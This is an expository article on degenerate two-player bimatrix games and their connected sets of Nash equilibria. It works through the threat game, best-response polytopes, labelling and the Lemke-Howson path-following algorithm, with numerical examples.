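# Degenerate bimatrix games and their connected sets of Nash equilibria

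## Two-player games, best responses and ties

A bimatrix game models two players who each choose from a finite list of options without knowing the other's choice. Two tables, one for each player, list that player's payoff for every combination of choices. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. For almost all payoffs, a bimatrix game has finitely many isolated equilibria. A game is degenerate if it has certain ties between payoffs, and its equilibria may then fill a line segment, a polygon, or several such pieces that touch.

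In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined equilibrium for any finite number of players and illustrated the definition with six small two-player games. Two of the six are degenerate, and in one of these every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A bimatrix game has two payoff tables, A for player 1 and B for player 2, each with m rows and n columns. If player 1 chooses row i and player 2 chooses column j, player 1 earns aᵢⱼ and player 2 earns bᵢⱼ. The rows are player 1's pure strategies, and the columns are player 2's.

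A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy x of player 1 is a list of probabilities (x₁, …, xₘ) that add up to 1; a mixed strategy y of player 2 is a similar list for the n columns. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy whose support has a single member.

Against a given y, player 1's expected payoff from row i is aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₙyₙ, the i-th entry of the vector Ay. If he mixes according to x, his expected payoff is the average of these row payoffs with weights x₁, …, xₘ, which is xᵀAy. Player 2 likewise earns xᵀBy, and her expected payoff from column j alone is the j-th entry of Bᵀx. A best response to y is a strategy of player 1 with the highest expected payoff against y, and player 2's best responses to x are defined in the same way. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which each strategy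 is a best response to the other.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. His proof uses a map that adjusts any pair of mixed strategies in two steps. First, each pure strategy that would earn its player more than the current mixture gains weight in proportion to the advantage. Then each player's weights are rescaled to sum to 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves some pair unchanged. At that pair, each player's least profitable strategy in the support earns no more than the average, so it gains no weight in the first step, and it would lose weight in the rescaling if any of that player's other strategies had gained. Since the pair is unchanged, no strategy gained weight, so no pure strategy does better than the current mixture and the pair is an equilibrium.

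### The best-response condition

The definition of a best response compares x with infinitely many other mixtures. Nash reduced the comparison to a finite one:

*x is a best response to y exactly when every pure strategy in the support of x has the highest expected payoff against y that any pure strategy has.*

For the proof, let u be the largest entry of Ay, that is, the most that any single row earns against y. Because the probabilities in x sum to 1, the amount by which x falls short of u is

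u − xᵀAy = x₁(u − (Ay)₁) + … + xₘ(u − (Ay)ₘ).

No term on the right can be negative, so no mixture gives a higher payoff than the best row. The shortfall is zero exactly when every term is zero, that is, when (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row i with xᵢ > 0. This proves both directions of the condition.

Mixing never gives a player a higher payoff than her best pure strategy, because the payoff from a mixture is a "weighted average" of the payoffs from the pure strategies in it (*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, 2021). A player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent between all the strategies in her mixture, so her own payoff does not depend on the probabilities she gives them. Those probabilities must instead make the other player's strategy a best response to hers.

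The condition puts a demand on the strategies that a player uses and none on the strategies that she leaves out. Everything with positive probability must be a best response, but a best response may have probability zero. In *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) the description of an equilibrium is accordingly that each pure strategy is a best response or has probability zero, with "(or both)" added in brackets. The case in the brackets is an unplayed best response: a strategy that would do just as well as the ones in use, and that the player nevertheless never picks. (If one treats "is a best response" and "has probability zero" as labels on points of two polytopes, an equilibrium becomes a pair of points that carry all the labels between them.)

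In Nash's sixth example, each player has two options. Both players earn 1 if both choose their first option, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second option is an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone still gets 0. The first option is therefore also a best response for each player, although neither plays it. Nash listed this equilibrium as "an example of instability".

### Degenerate games by counting

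A bimatrix game is nondegenerate if, for every mixed strategy of either player, the number of the opponent's pure best responses is at most the size of the strategy's support. Otherwise, the game is degenerate. In particular, each pure strategy in a nondegenerate game has exactly one best response. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 2002) gives this modern definition, and *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) adopts it from there.

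What the definition buys is a chain of inequalities. If (x, y) is an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game, then

size of x's support ≤ number of best responses to y ≤ size of y's support ≤ number of best responses to x ≤ size of x's support.

The first and third steps follow from the best-response condition, and the second and fourth follow from nondegeneracy. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four numbers are equal. Hence both players use the same number of pure strategies, and each player uses all of their pure best responses.

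Equal supports also explain why the equilibria of a nondegenerate game are isolated. Suppose both supports have size k. Player 2's k unknown probabilities must sum to 1, which is one equation, and must make player 1 indifferent between his k rows, which takes k − 1 more equations. This gives k equations for k unknowns, and nondegeneracy ensures that none of the equations is redundant.

In von Stengel's running example, player 1 chooses one of three rows and player 2 chooses one of two columns. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

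| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| middle | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |
| bottom | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

This game is nondegenerate and has three equilibria. In the first, player 1 plays bottom and player 2 plays left. In the second, player 1 plays middle and bottom with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and player 2 plays left and right with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3 from middle or bottom and 2 from top, while player 2's is 8/3 from either column. In the third, player 1 plays top and middle with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and player 2 plays left and right with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

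If player 2's payoff in the bottom right cell, c, rises from 3 to 4, player 1's payoffs do not change, so player 2's mixture in the second equilibrium stays at (2/3, 1/3). To keep player 2 indifferent, player 1 must play middle with probability (4 − c)/(6 − c), which falls from 1/3 at c = 3 to 0 at c = 4. At c = 4, player 1 plays bottom with certainty in both equilibria, and they differ only in player 2's strategy. Player 2 then earns 4 from either column, so any mixture is a best response to bottom. Bottom is a best response for player 1 as long as player 2 plays left with probability at least 2/3. All these strategy pairs are equilibria, and they form a segment joining the two equilibria that were previously separate. The game also becomes degenerate at c = 4, because bottom has a support of size one but two pure best responses.

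This happened only because c was exactly 4. Von Stengel explains why such coincidences are rare in general. Suppose we draw every payoff independently from a continuous distribution such as the normal. The definition of degeneracy covers infinitely many mixed strategies, but we need to consider only finitely many combinations of rows and columns. An excess best response in any of them requires at least one payoff to satisfy an exact equation, which happens with probability zero. He notes that the argument's weak point is the assumption of independence, because when the tables come from a game tree, one outcome of the tree can fill several cells and create ties.

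### The threat game

Savani and von Stengel (2014), in *Game Theory Explorer*, a paper on their software for solving games, use a very small game of this sort. Player 1 moves first. If he chooses T, the game ends and the payoffs are 1 to him and 3 to player 2. If he chooses B, player 2 decides between l, after which both get 0, and r, after which both get 2. As a pair of tables, with his payoff first in each cell:

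| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In matrix form, A = [[1, 1], [0, 2]] and B = [[3, 3], [0, 2]]. Because B is the name of both a matrix and a strategy, we call the strategy "row B". The tie is in the top row. If player 1 chooses T, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3 whichever column player 2 chooses. The game is therefore degenerate, because the pure strategy T has two pure best responses.

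To find all the equilibria, let p be the probability of row B and q the probability of column r. Player 2 earns 3(1 − p) from l and 3(1 − p) + 2p from r, which is 2p more.

If p is positive, then r is player 2's only best response and q = 1. Against r, player 1 gets 1 from T and 2 from B, so he plays B for certain. This gives the equilibrium (B, r), with a payoff of 2 for each player.

If p = 0, the difference vanishes and player 2 may mix as she likes. It remains to check player 1. He gets 1 from T and 0 · (1 − q) + 2 · q = 2q from row B, and T is a best response as long as

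2q ≤ 1, that is, q ≤ 1/2.

So there is an equilibrium for every q between 0 and 1/2, in which player 1 chooses T and player 2 plays l with probability at least 1/2. Savani and von Stengel describe player 2 as threatening to choose l. Carrying out the threat would lower her payoff, since after row B she gets 0 from l and 2 from r, but she never has to do so while player 1 chooses T. She prefers these equilibria, which give her 3, to (B, r), which gives her 2.

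In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, player 2's probabilities must satisfy an equation that keeps player 1 indifferent between several rows. Here player 1 uses only one row, so her probabilities only have to satisfy an inequality, which allows a range of values. Counting unknowns gives the same result, since her two probabilities have to satisfy only one equation, that they sum to 1, which leaves one dimension free.

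Different equilibria in this range violate different conclusions that hold for nondegenerate games. Player 2's mixed strategies appear below as (probability of l, probability of r).

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Support sizes | Unplayed best response | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | none | 2, 2 |
| T | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | column r | 1, 3 |
| T | (1 − q, q) with 0 < q < 1/2 | 1 and 2 | none | 1, 3 |
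| T | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 and 2 | row B | 1, 3 |

At the end point (1/2, 1/2), row B gives player 1 a payoff of 1, the same as T, so B is a best response that he plays with probability zero. Any more weight on r would make B strictly better than T, so the range stops there. At the other end, where player 2 plays l for certain, she has the unplayed best response, since r would also give her 3. The range stops there because the probability of r is already zero. Between the two ends, both players use all their best responses, but their supports have different sizes.

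A tie does not always have such consequences. Suppose only player 1's payoff from T in this game changes, from 1 to −1. Player 2 is still indifferent at T, so the game is still degenerate, because the counting definition covers all mixed strategies, including those that no equilibrium uses. But row B now earns player 1 more than T whatever player 2 does, so he never plays T in equilibrium, and (B, r) is the only equilibrium. Nash's sixth example is also degenerate, and its tie does occur in equilibrium, but it has just two equilibria, both isolated. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* accordingly says only that a degenerate game "may have" infinite sets of equilibria.

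### Connected sets and components

A pair of mixed strategies is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities. In the threat game, each pair has two coordinates, p and q, and the pairs fill a square. The equilibria are the segment with p = 0 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/2, and the corner p = q = 1.

A set of equilibria is connected if a continuous path within the set joins any two of its members. The segment is connected because player 2 can shift her mixture gradually from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), and each pair on the way is an equilibrium. A component is a connected set of equilibria that is not part of a larger one. The part of the segment with q between 0 and 1/4 is connected but is not a component, because the whole segment contains it. The whole segment is one component of the threat game. The corner (B, r) is another, since a path from the segment to the corner would have to pass through values of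 p strictly between 0 and 1, where there are no equilibria. An isolated equilibrium is a component with a single member, and a nondegenerate game has only components of this kind.

The segment includes its end point (1/2, 1/2), even though a best response goes unplayed there. More generally, Nash observed that the equilibria of a finite game form a closed set, because equations between continuous functions define them. The limit of any convergent sequence of equilibria is therefore also an equilibrium.

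Components can be larger than a segment. In Nash's fourth example, each player's payoff is 1 or 0 depending only on what the other player does. Neither player can affect their own payoff, so every strategy is a best response to every strategy of the other player, and the single component is the entire square of mixed strategy pairs. Each player's equilibrium payoff takes every value from 0 to 1 on this component, so payoffs need not be constant on a component as they are along the segment in the threat game.

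A degenerate game may also have no isolated equilibrium. Savani and von Stengel analyse a game from Bagwell (1995) in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 sees the choice before she responds. After T, she can pick l, with payoffs (5, 2), or r, with payoffs (3, 1). After B, she can pick a, with payoffs (6, 3), or b, with payoffs (4, 4). Her four pure strategies, la, lb, ra and rb, each specify a response to T and a response to B.

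If player 1 chooses T, player 2's best responses are la and lb, which differ only in how she would react to B. Let s be the probability of la. Player 1 would earn 6s + 4(1 − s) from B, which is no more than his 5 from T exactly when s ≤ 1/2. If he chooses B, her best responses are lb and rb. Now let s be the probability of lb. He would earn 5s + 3(1 − s) from T, which is no more than his 4 from B, again exactly when s ≤ 1/2. If he mixes T and B, her only best response is lb, against which he strictly prefers T, so he doesn't mix in any equilibrium. The game therefore has two components of equilibria, both segments. Players 1 and 2 earn 5 and 2 on the component where he chooses T, and 4 each on the one where he chooses B.

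## 1951–1964: Equilibria as matching points of two polytopes

When Nash wrote, game theorists already understood the equilibria of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that B = −A. Equilibrium strategies in such a game are interchangeable: if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, then so are (x′, y) and (x, y′). Player 1 wants the payoff xᵀAy to be large and player 2 wants it to be small, which gives the chain

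x′ᵀAy ≤ xᵀAy ≤ xᵀAy′ ≤ x′ᵀAy′ ≤ x′ᵀAy.

The first and third steps hold because x is a best response to y, and x′ to y′. The second and fourth hold because y is a best response to x, and y′ to x′. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Hence x′ is also a best response to y, and y to x′, so (x′, y) is an equilibrium. The same argument works for (x, y′). The equalities also imply that all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, which need not happen in other games, as Nash pointed out in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950).

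Each player's equilibrium strategies also form a convex set, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. Player 2's equilibrium strategies are the solutions y of a linear program that minimises a number u, subject to no row giving player 1 a payoff above u. Player 1's solve the dual program. Von Stengel traces this connection to von Neumann and Dantzig in the late 1940s.

*Degenerate games*, a documentation page for the Python game theory library Nashpy, gives an example with ties. Player 1's payoffs are as follows, and player 2's are their negatives.

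| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| row 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 never uses column 3, because she always loses 1 there. Her only equilibrium strategy is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Player 1 has to play row 1 with probability 1/2. Since rows 2 and 3 are identical, he may split the other 1/2 between them in any proportion. The equilibria form a single segment, along which player 1 gets −1/2.

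### Nash's sub-solutions

Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable in this way. Many games are not, including his third example, in which both players earn 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. Each of the two matches is an equilibrium, but if player 1 uses the strategy from one match and player 2 uses the strategy from the other, both players lose 10.

For such games Nash defined a sub-solution, a set of equilibria that are interchangeable among themselves and that no larger set of this kind contains. He proved that every sub-solution of a two-player game has the form S × T: it consists of all pairs of a strategy from S and a strategy from T. Both sets are closed and convex. Convexity follows from the linearity of expected payoffs. If x and x′ are both in S, then each is a best response to every y in T, and so is their average. Every y in T is a best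 response to x and to x′, and therefore also to the average. (Later authors call these sets maximal Nash subsets.)

The threat game has two sub-solutions, the segment on which player 1 chooses T and the single equilibrium (B, r). They cannot be combined into one because player 1 prefers B to T against r. In Nash's fourth example, where every strategy pair is an equilibrium and payoffs vary, the whole square of pairs is one sub-solution.

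Nash also proved that in solvable games the sets of equilibrium strategies are polyhedral, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities define them. He fixed one player's equilibrium strategy, which makes all the remaining conditions linear in the other player's strategy. The methods developed in the following years for computing equilibria use the same linearity.

### Searching the corners

Vorob'ev's *Equilibrium Points in Bimatrix Games* (1958) gave the first algorithm for computing all equilibria of a bimatrix game, and Kuhn simplified it in 1961. Both versions use the vertices of two polyhedra. The first polyhedron consists of all pairs (x, v) where x is a mixed strategy of player 1 and v is at least player 2's payoff from every column (Bᵀx ≤ v in each entry). The second consists of all pairs (y, u) where y is a mixed strategy of player 2 and Ay ≤ u in each entry.

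The inequalities ensure that no row earns more than u, which indifference equations alone do not. In von Stengel's 3 × 2 game, with player 1's rows (0, 6), (2, 5) and (3, 3), player 2's mixture (1/2, 1/2) gives the top and bottom rows a payoff of 3 each. A search that only equalised payoffs would have to consider this mixture and then reject it, because the middle row earns 3.5. At a vertex of the polyhedron, the inequalities guarantee that the rows that attain u are best responses. There are also fewer cases to check. If player 2 has two columns and player 1 has m rows, the second polyhedron has at most m + 1 vertices, whereas player 1 has about m²/2 supports of size one or two.

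In 1964 Mangasarian published a method that he considered simpler than those of Vorob'ev and Kuhn, together with a computer program. It tests pairs of vertices with a single expression,

xᵀ(A + B)y − u − v.

Since no row has a payoff above u and no column has a payoff above v, we have xᵀAy ≤ u and xᵀBy ≤ v, so the expression is never positive. It equals zero exactly when both players attain these upper bounds, that is, at an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, A + B = 0 and the expression reduces to −u − v. Player 2 then has to make u small and player 1 has to make v small, and neither task depends on the other player's strategy. In other games the term xᵀ(A + B)y remains, so the two tasks interact.

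In 1964, Lemke and Howson used the same linear structure to give a new proof that an equilibrium exists. Their algorithm follows a path along edges until it reaches an equilibrium. The proof uses no fixed-point theorem and is valid over any ordered field, such as the rational numbers. A bimatrix game with rational payoffs therefore has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. This fails for three players, because each player's expected payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities. A three-player poker game that Nash solved in 1951 has only one equilibrium, and one of its probabilities is (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

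### Constructing P and Q

The payoff variables u and v can go. Take a mixed strategy x and let v be player 2's best-response payoff against it, which we assume to be positive. Dividing Bᵀx ≤ v by v gives the same inequality for x/v, with 1 on the right. If we now write x for the rescaled vector, and treat y in the same way, we obtain the two best-response polytopes

P = {x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ 1} and Q = {y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ 1}.

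The entries of a point in P need not sum to 1, but dividing a nonzero point by the sum of its entries gives a mixed strategy. If some column's inequality holds with equality at the point, player 2's best-response payoff is the reciprocal of that sum. In the threat game, for example, the point (1/3, 0) becomes the strategy (1, 0), or T, and player 2's best-response payoff is 3.

A polytope is a bounded polyhedron, and P and Q are bounded exactly when best-response payoffs are always positive. If Ay ≤ 0 held for some mixed strategy y, every positive multiple of y would satisfy Ay ≤ 1, and Q would be unbounded. Adding a large enough constant to all of each player's payoffs makes P and Q bounded without changing any best response.

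### Labels

Labels record which inequalities hold with equality at a point. Their use here goes back to Shapley's exposition of 1974. Each pure strategy of either player is a label, m + n in all. A point x of P has

- the label i, for a row i, if xᵢ = 0;
- the label j, for a column j, if (Bᵀx)ⱼ = 1, so that column j is a best response to x.

A point y of Q has label j if yⱼ = 0 and label i if (Ay)ᵢ = 1. A pair (x, y) is completely labelled if every pure strategy is a label of x, y, or both.

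*Apart from the pair (0, 0), the completely labelled pairs in P × Q are exactly the Nash equilibria, after rescaling.*

To prove this, we rescale an equilibrium so that both best-response payoffs are 1. If row i has probability zero, then i is a label of x. If it has positive probability, then by the best-response condition it is a best response to y, so (Ay)ᵢ = 1 and i is a label of y. The same reasoning applies to the columns, so no label is missing.

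Conversely, let (x, y) be completely labelled with x nonzero. Some row i then has xᵢ > 0, so its label must come from y, which means that (Ay)ᵢ = 1. Hence y is also nonzero, and 1 is the largest entry of Ay. Every row with positive probability attains this maximum for the same reason. Since y is nonzero, the same argument with the players exchanged shows that every column with positive probability is a best response to x. By the best-response condition, the rescaled pair is an equilibrium. The proof is the same if we start from a nonzero y.

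The exception is (0, 0), which has all labels because every probability is zero, but cannot be rescaled into a pair of mixed strategies. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* uses its usual name, the artificial equilibrium.

The theorem holds for all bimatrix games, degenerate or not, and explains why Mangasarian could restrict his search to vertices. Given an equilibrium (x, y), the points of P that have at least the labels of x form a face of P, such as an edge or a single vertex, and the points of Q that have at least the labels of y form a face of Q. Any vertex of the first face and any vertex of the second together have every label, and x and y are weighted averages of the vertices of their respective faces. The finitely many extreme equilibria, which are pairs of vertices, therefore determine all the others.

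### The threat game in P and Q

With A = [[1, 1], [0, 2]] and B = [[3, 3], [0, 2]], both polytopes are polygons in the plane. P consists of the points with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and

3x₁ ≤ 1 (label l), 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 (label r).

Q consists of the points with y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 (label T), 2y₂ ≤ 1 (label B).

P is a triangle and Q has four corners.

| Polytope | Vertex | Labels | Mixed strategy |
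|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | T, B | none |
| P | (1/3, 0) | B, l, r | T |
| P | (0, 1/2) | T, r | row B |
| Q | (0, 0) | l, r | none |
| Q | (1, 0) | r, T | l |
| Q | (1/2, 1/2) | T, B | l and r, each with probability 1/2 |
| Q | (0, 1/2) | l, B | r |

The point (1/3, 0) has three labels. It has B because x₂ = 0, and l and r because both column inequalities hold with equality. A point in the plane normally has at most two labels, because it lies on at most two boundary lines.

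The vertex (1/3, 0) of P has every label except T, so it can be paired with any point of Q that has label T. These points form the edge between the vertices (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), and pairing them with (1/3, 0) gives the segment of equilibria in which player 2 threatens to play l. The vertex (0, 1/2) of P is missing the labels l and B. Only the vertex (0, 1/2) of Q has both, and this pair gives the isolated equilibrium (B, r).

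A label that occurs in both P and Q belongs to an unplayed best response. The repeated label is r at one end of the segment and B at the other. In between, each of the four labels occurs exactly once, three in P and one in Q.

### Four equivalent conditions

Under the original definition, a game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than it has pure strategies in its support. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* proves this equivalent to eight other conditions, some of which were previously known only to be sufficient. For games with positive best-response payoffs, three of the eight help locate the source of a tie.

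In a nondegenerate game, no point of P has more than m labels, and no point of Q has more than n. For a mixed strategy x, the number of labels is the number of best responses to x plus the number of unused rows, which is m minus the size of the support. This total exceeds m exactly when there are more best responses than rows in the support. The two points of a nondegenerate equilibrium must together have all m + n labels, so each label occurs exactly once. If a point in one polytope has an extra label, its partner in the other must have fewer labels and can therefore vary more freely.

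Lemke and Howson defined nondegeneracy essentially as a full-rank condition. For every mixed strategy y, the rows of A that are best responses to y, restricted to the columns in the support of y, must be linearly independent. This means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Likewise, for every mixed strategy x, the columns of the corresponding block of B must be linearly independent.

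Independent rows cannot outnumber the columns, so full rank implies the bound on the number of best responses. For the converse, suppose that no point of Q has more than n labels, but that the equations for the labels of some point are linearly dependent. The point can then move in some direction without losing a label. Since Q is bounded, the point eventually reaches a position where another inequality becomes an equation. It now has more labels, and their equations are still dependent, so the step can be repeated until some point has more than n labels, a contradiction. The equations yⱼ = 0 only delete columns of A, so the independence of all the equations reduces to the independence of the rows in the block.

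In the threat game, the block of B for the strategy T is [3 3], whose two columns are dependent. A tie can also occur without two equal payoffs in the same column. Lowering player 1's payoff in the middle right cell of von Stengel's 3 × 2 game from 5 to 4 changes his rows to (0, 6), (2, 4) and (3, 3). Neither column repeats a number, but all three rows earn 3 against (1/2, 1/2). The rows are dependent because there are three of them and each has length two.

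The requirement of positive payoffs matters here. In matching pennies, player 1's rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are linearly dependent, yet the game is nondegenerate. Both rows earn 0 against the mixed strategy (1/2, 1/2). Adding 2 to every payoff gives the linearly independent rows (1, 3) and (3, 1) without changing the players' incentives.

**Simple polytopes and dominance.** A polytope of dimension d is simple if no point lies on more than d of its facets, which are its faces of dimension d − 1. The last condition requires P and Q to be simple. It also requires that if a pure strategy is weakly dominated by another strategy, pure or mixed, or always has the same payoffs as one, then some strategy must dominate it strictly, by doing better against everything the opponent can play. An extra label can therefore come from the shape of a polytope or from an inequality that is not needed to describe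 that shape.

In von Stengel's 3 × 2 game, the polytope P changes shape when c, again player 2's payoff in the bottom right cell, reaches 4. The column inequalities for P are x₁ + 4x₃ ≤ 1 and 2x₂ + cx₃ ≤ 1. For c = 3, an edge joins the vertices (0, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1/8, 1/4). As c rises, the second vertex moves along (0, (4 − c)/8, 1/4) and meets the first at c = 4. P is then a pyramid with a rectangular base, and four facets meet at its apex instead of three. Neither column dominates the other, so the extra label at the apex comes only from the shape of P.

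In the threat game, by contrast, P is a triangle and therefore simple. Its extra label comes from column l, which r weakly dominates: r gives player 2 the same payoff against row T and a higher one against row B. The inequality for l, 3x₁ ≤ 1, follows from 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, so removing it would leave the triangle unchanged. But it holds with equality at one corner, which adds a label there. If player 2's payoff from l against T were only 2, r would strictly dominate l. The inequality would become 2x₁ ≤ 1, which no point of the triangle satisfies with equality, and the game would be nondegenerate.

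Duplicate strategies have a similar effect on a whole facet. The zero-sum game from Nashpy has two identical rows, so two inequalities describe the same facet of Q (after we add 2 to player 1's payoffs to make Q bounded). Deleting one row would not change Q, but it would remove a label from every point of that facet. When Nashpy searches this game by supports, it returns only the two end points of the segment. The documentation warns of "unexpected results" in degenerate games.

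### Measure zero and whole-number payoffs

The set of degenerate games has measure zero, which means that it has no volume in the space of all payoff tables of a given size. A determinant makes the reason explicit. Suppose that a strategy y with support of size k has at least k + 1 best responses, each earning u. Take k + 1 of these rows, keep the k columns in the support, and append a column of ones. The result is a square matrix M with

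M (y, −u) = 0,

where y now lists only the k positive probabilities. A square matrix that sends a nonzero vector to zero has determinant zero. For k = 1, the equation det M = 0 just means that two payoffs in a column are equal. For the rows (0, 6), (2, 4) and (3, 3), it is the less obvious equation that ties all three at (1/2, 1/2).

Each determinant is a polynomial in the payoffs that is not identically zero, so its zeros form a set of volume zero. A game of fixed size has only finitely many such determinants, so the union of these sets also has volume zero. Almost every small change in the payoffs of a degenerate game therefore makes it nondegenerate, provided that each payoff can change independently.

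This argument does not apply to payoffs written as small whole numbers. Suppose we draw all eight payoffs of a 2 × 2 game independently and uniformly from the integers 0 to 9. A strategy that mixes both options cannot have more than two best responses, so only pure strategies can make the game degenerate. That happens if player 1's two payoffs in one of the columns are equal, or player 2's two payoffs in one of the rows. There are four such pairs of payoffs, no two of which share a number, and each is tied with probability 1/10. The chance of a degenerate game is therefore

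1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439,

or about 34%. With integers from 0 to 99 it falls to about 4%.

Larger tables have more places for ties. In a 3 × 3 game with payoffs from 0 to 9, each pure strategy has a unique best response with probability 0.855. There are six pure strategies, so the probability that at least one of them has several best responses is 1 − 0.855⁶, or about 61%, not counting ties at mixed strategies.

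More precise payoffs also don't remove ties when one outcome fills several cells, as T does in the threat game. Any new payoff for T, even one drawn from a continuous distribution, would appear in both cells of the top row, so player 2 would still be indifferent between them.

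## 1964–1974: Following a path to one equilibrium when ties occur

Vorob'ev, Kuhn and Mangasarian searched for equilibria among all the vertices of two polyhedra, and the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Lemke and Howson (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*, gave a method that visits only the vertices along one path and stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. They stated it for nondegenerate games and suggested a way to extend it to degenerate ones.

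### Dropping and picking up labels

In Shapley's 1974 formulation, the algorithm starts at the artificial equilibrium (0, 0) and moves a pair of points, x in P and y in Q, one at a time.

1. Choose any label k and drop it. If k is a row, x leaves 0 along the edge of P on which only that label is lost. If k is a column, y does the same in Q.
2. At the other end of the edge, the moving point picks up a new label.
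3. If the new label is k, stop. The pair is completely labelled, so it is an equilibrium.
4. Otherwise the other point already has the new label. Drop this duplicate there, by moving the other point along an edge, and go back to step 2.

In von Stengel's 3 × 2 game, the inequalities of P are x₁ + 4x₃ ≤ 1 (left) and 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 (right). The inequalities of Q are 6y₂ ≤ 1 (top), 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1 (middle) and 3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1 (bottom). When the missing label is middle, the path has four edges.

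| Edge | Label dropped | New point | Label picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle, in P | x = (0, 1/2, 0) | right |
| 2 | right, in Q | y = (0, 1/6) | top |
| 3 | top, in P | x = (1, 1/2, 0) | left |
| 4 | left, in Q | y = (1/12, 1/6) | middle |

After rescaling, this is the third of the game's three equilibria, in which player 1 mixes top and middle.

Von Stengel also describes an economic interpretation of the path. After the second edge, player 1 plays middle and player 2 plays right, which is her best response. Player 1 would rather play top, which earns him 6 against right, while middle earns 5. A subsidy of 1 for playing middle would make it as good for him as top. The subsidy he needs shrinks along the last edge, and the algorithm stops when it reaches zero.

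### Why the path is unique and the number of equilibria odd

In a nondegenerate game, the only choice is which label to drop first. The lecture notes *Equilibrium Computation* prove this by counting neighbours. For a fixed missing label k, the proof considers all pairs of vertices that have every label except possibly k. Each vertex of P has exactly m labels, and each vertex of Q has exactly n. When one of a vertex's labels is dropped, the remaining equations determine a single edge to follow, and the vertex at the other end has exactly one new label. Two pairs are neighbours if one such move leads from one to the other.

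If a pair has all m + n labels, then no label occurs twice and only k can be dropped, so the pair has one neighbour. If k is missing, the two points still have m + n labels in total, but only m + n − 1 different ones, so exactly one label occurs twice. That label can be dropped in P or in Q, so the pair has two neighbours.

A finite collection in which every member has one or two neighbours consists of separate paths and cycles. The path from (0, 0) cannot return to a pair it has already visited, because that pair would then have too many neighbours. The path must therefore end, and it can end only at another completely labelled pair, which is an equilibrium.

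The same count gives the oddness theorem of Lemke and Howson:

*A nondegenerate bimatrix game has an odd number of equilibria.*

Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. The ends are (0, 0) and the equilibria, so the number of equilibria is odd. In the 3 × 2 game with middle missing, one path joins (0, 0) to the third equilibrium and a second path joins the other two equilibria. The theorem can fail for degenerate games, even those with finitely many equilibria. For instance, Nash's sixth example has two.

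*Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* (2025) extends these paths to games in which the players choose matrices instead of lists of probabilities. Conditions on eigenvalues replace labels, and for diagonal matrices they reduce to the usual conditions for a nondegenerate bimatrix game.

### Two runs on the threat game

In the threat game, let T be the missing label. Then x moves along the edge x₂ = 0 to (1/3, 0), the vertex of P with three labels, and picks up l and r together. Since y = (0, 0) already has both labels, both are now duplicates, and the algorithm does not specify which to drop.

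If we drop the label l, y moves along the edge y₂ = 0 to (1, 0), where it picks up the label T, and the algorithm stops at (T, l). This is the end of the segment of equilibria at which player 2 threatens to choose l with certainty.

If we instead drop r, y moves along the edge y₁ = 0 to (0, 1/2), where it picks up B. This label is a duplicate because x₂ = 0. Dropping B in P moves x along the edge 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. On this edge x also loses the label l, but y still has it, so only T is missing. At (0, 1/2), x picks up T, and the path ends at the isolated equilibrium (B, r).

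How the tie is broken therefore determines which component the algorithm finds, and whether the players earn 1 and 3 or earn 2 each. The counting argument fails at the pair x = (1/3, 0), y = (0, 0) because this pair has three neighbours, the starting point and the two possible continuations. Such branching can cause worse problems in larger games. In the lecture slides *Geometry of Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, von Stengel illustrates a path that runs back into itself, which cannot happen if every continuation is unique.

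### Pivoting and the minimum ratio test

A computer follows edges by rewriting equations. Each inequality receives a slack variable, the amount by which its left side falls short of its right side. For P in the threat game, the slack variables are

s(l) = 1 − 3x₁
s(r) = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂,

and all four variables must be at least 0. The variables on the right-hand side are nonbasic and have the value 0. The variables on the left are basic, and their values are the constants in their equations. Each nonbasic variable accounts for one label, so these equations describe the vertex (0, 0) with labels T and B.

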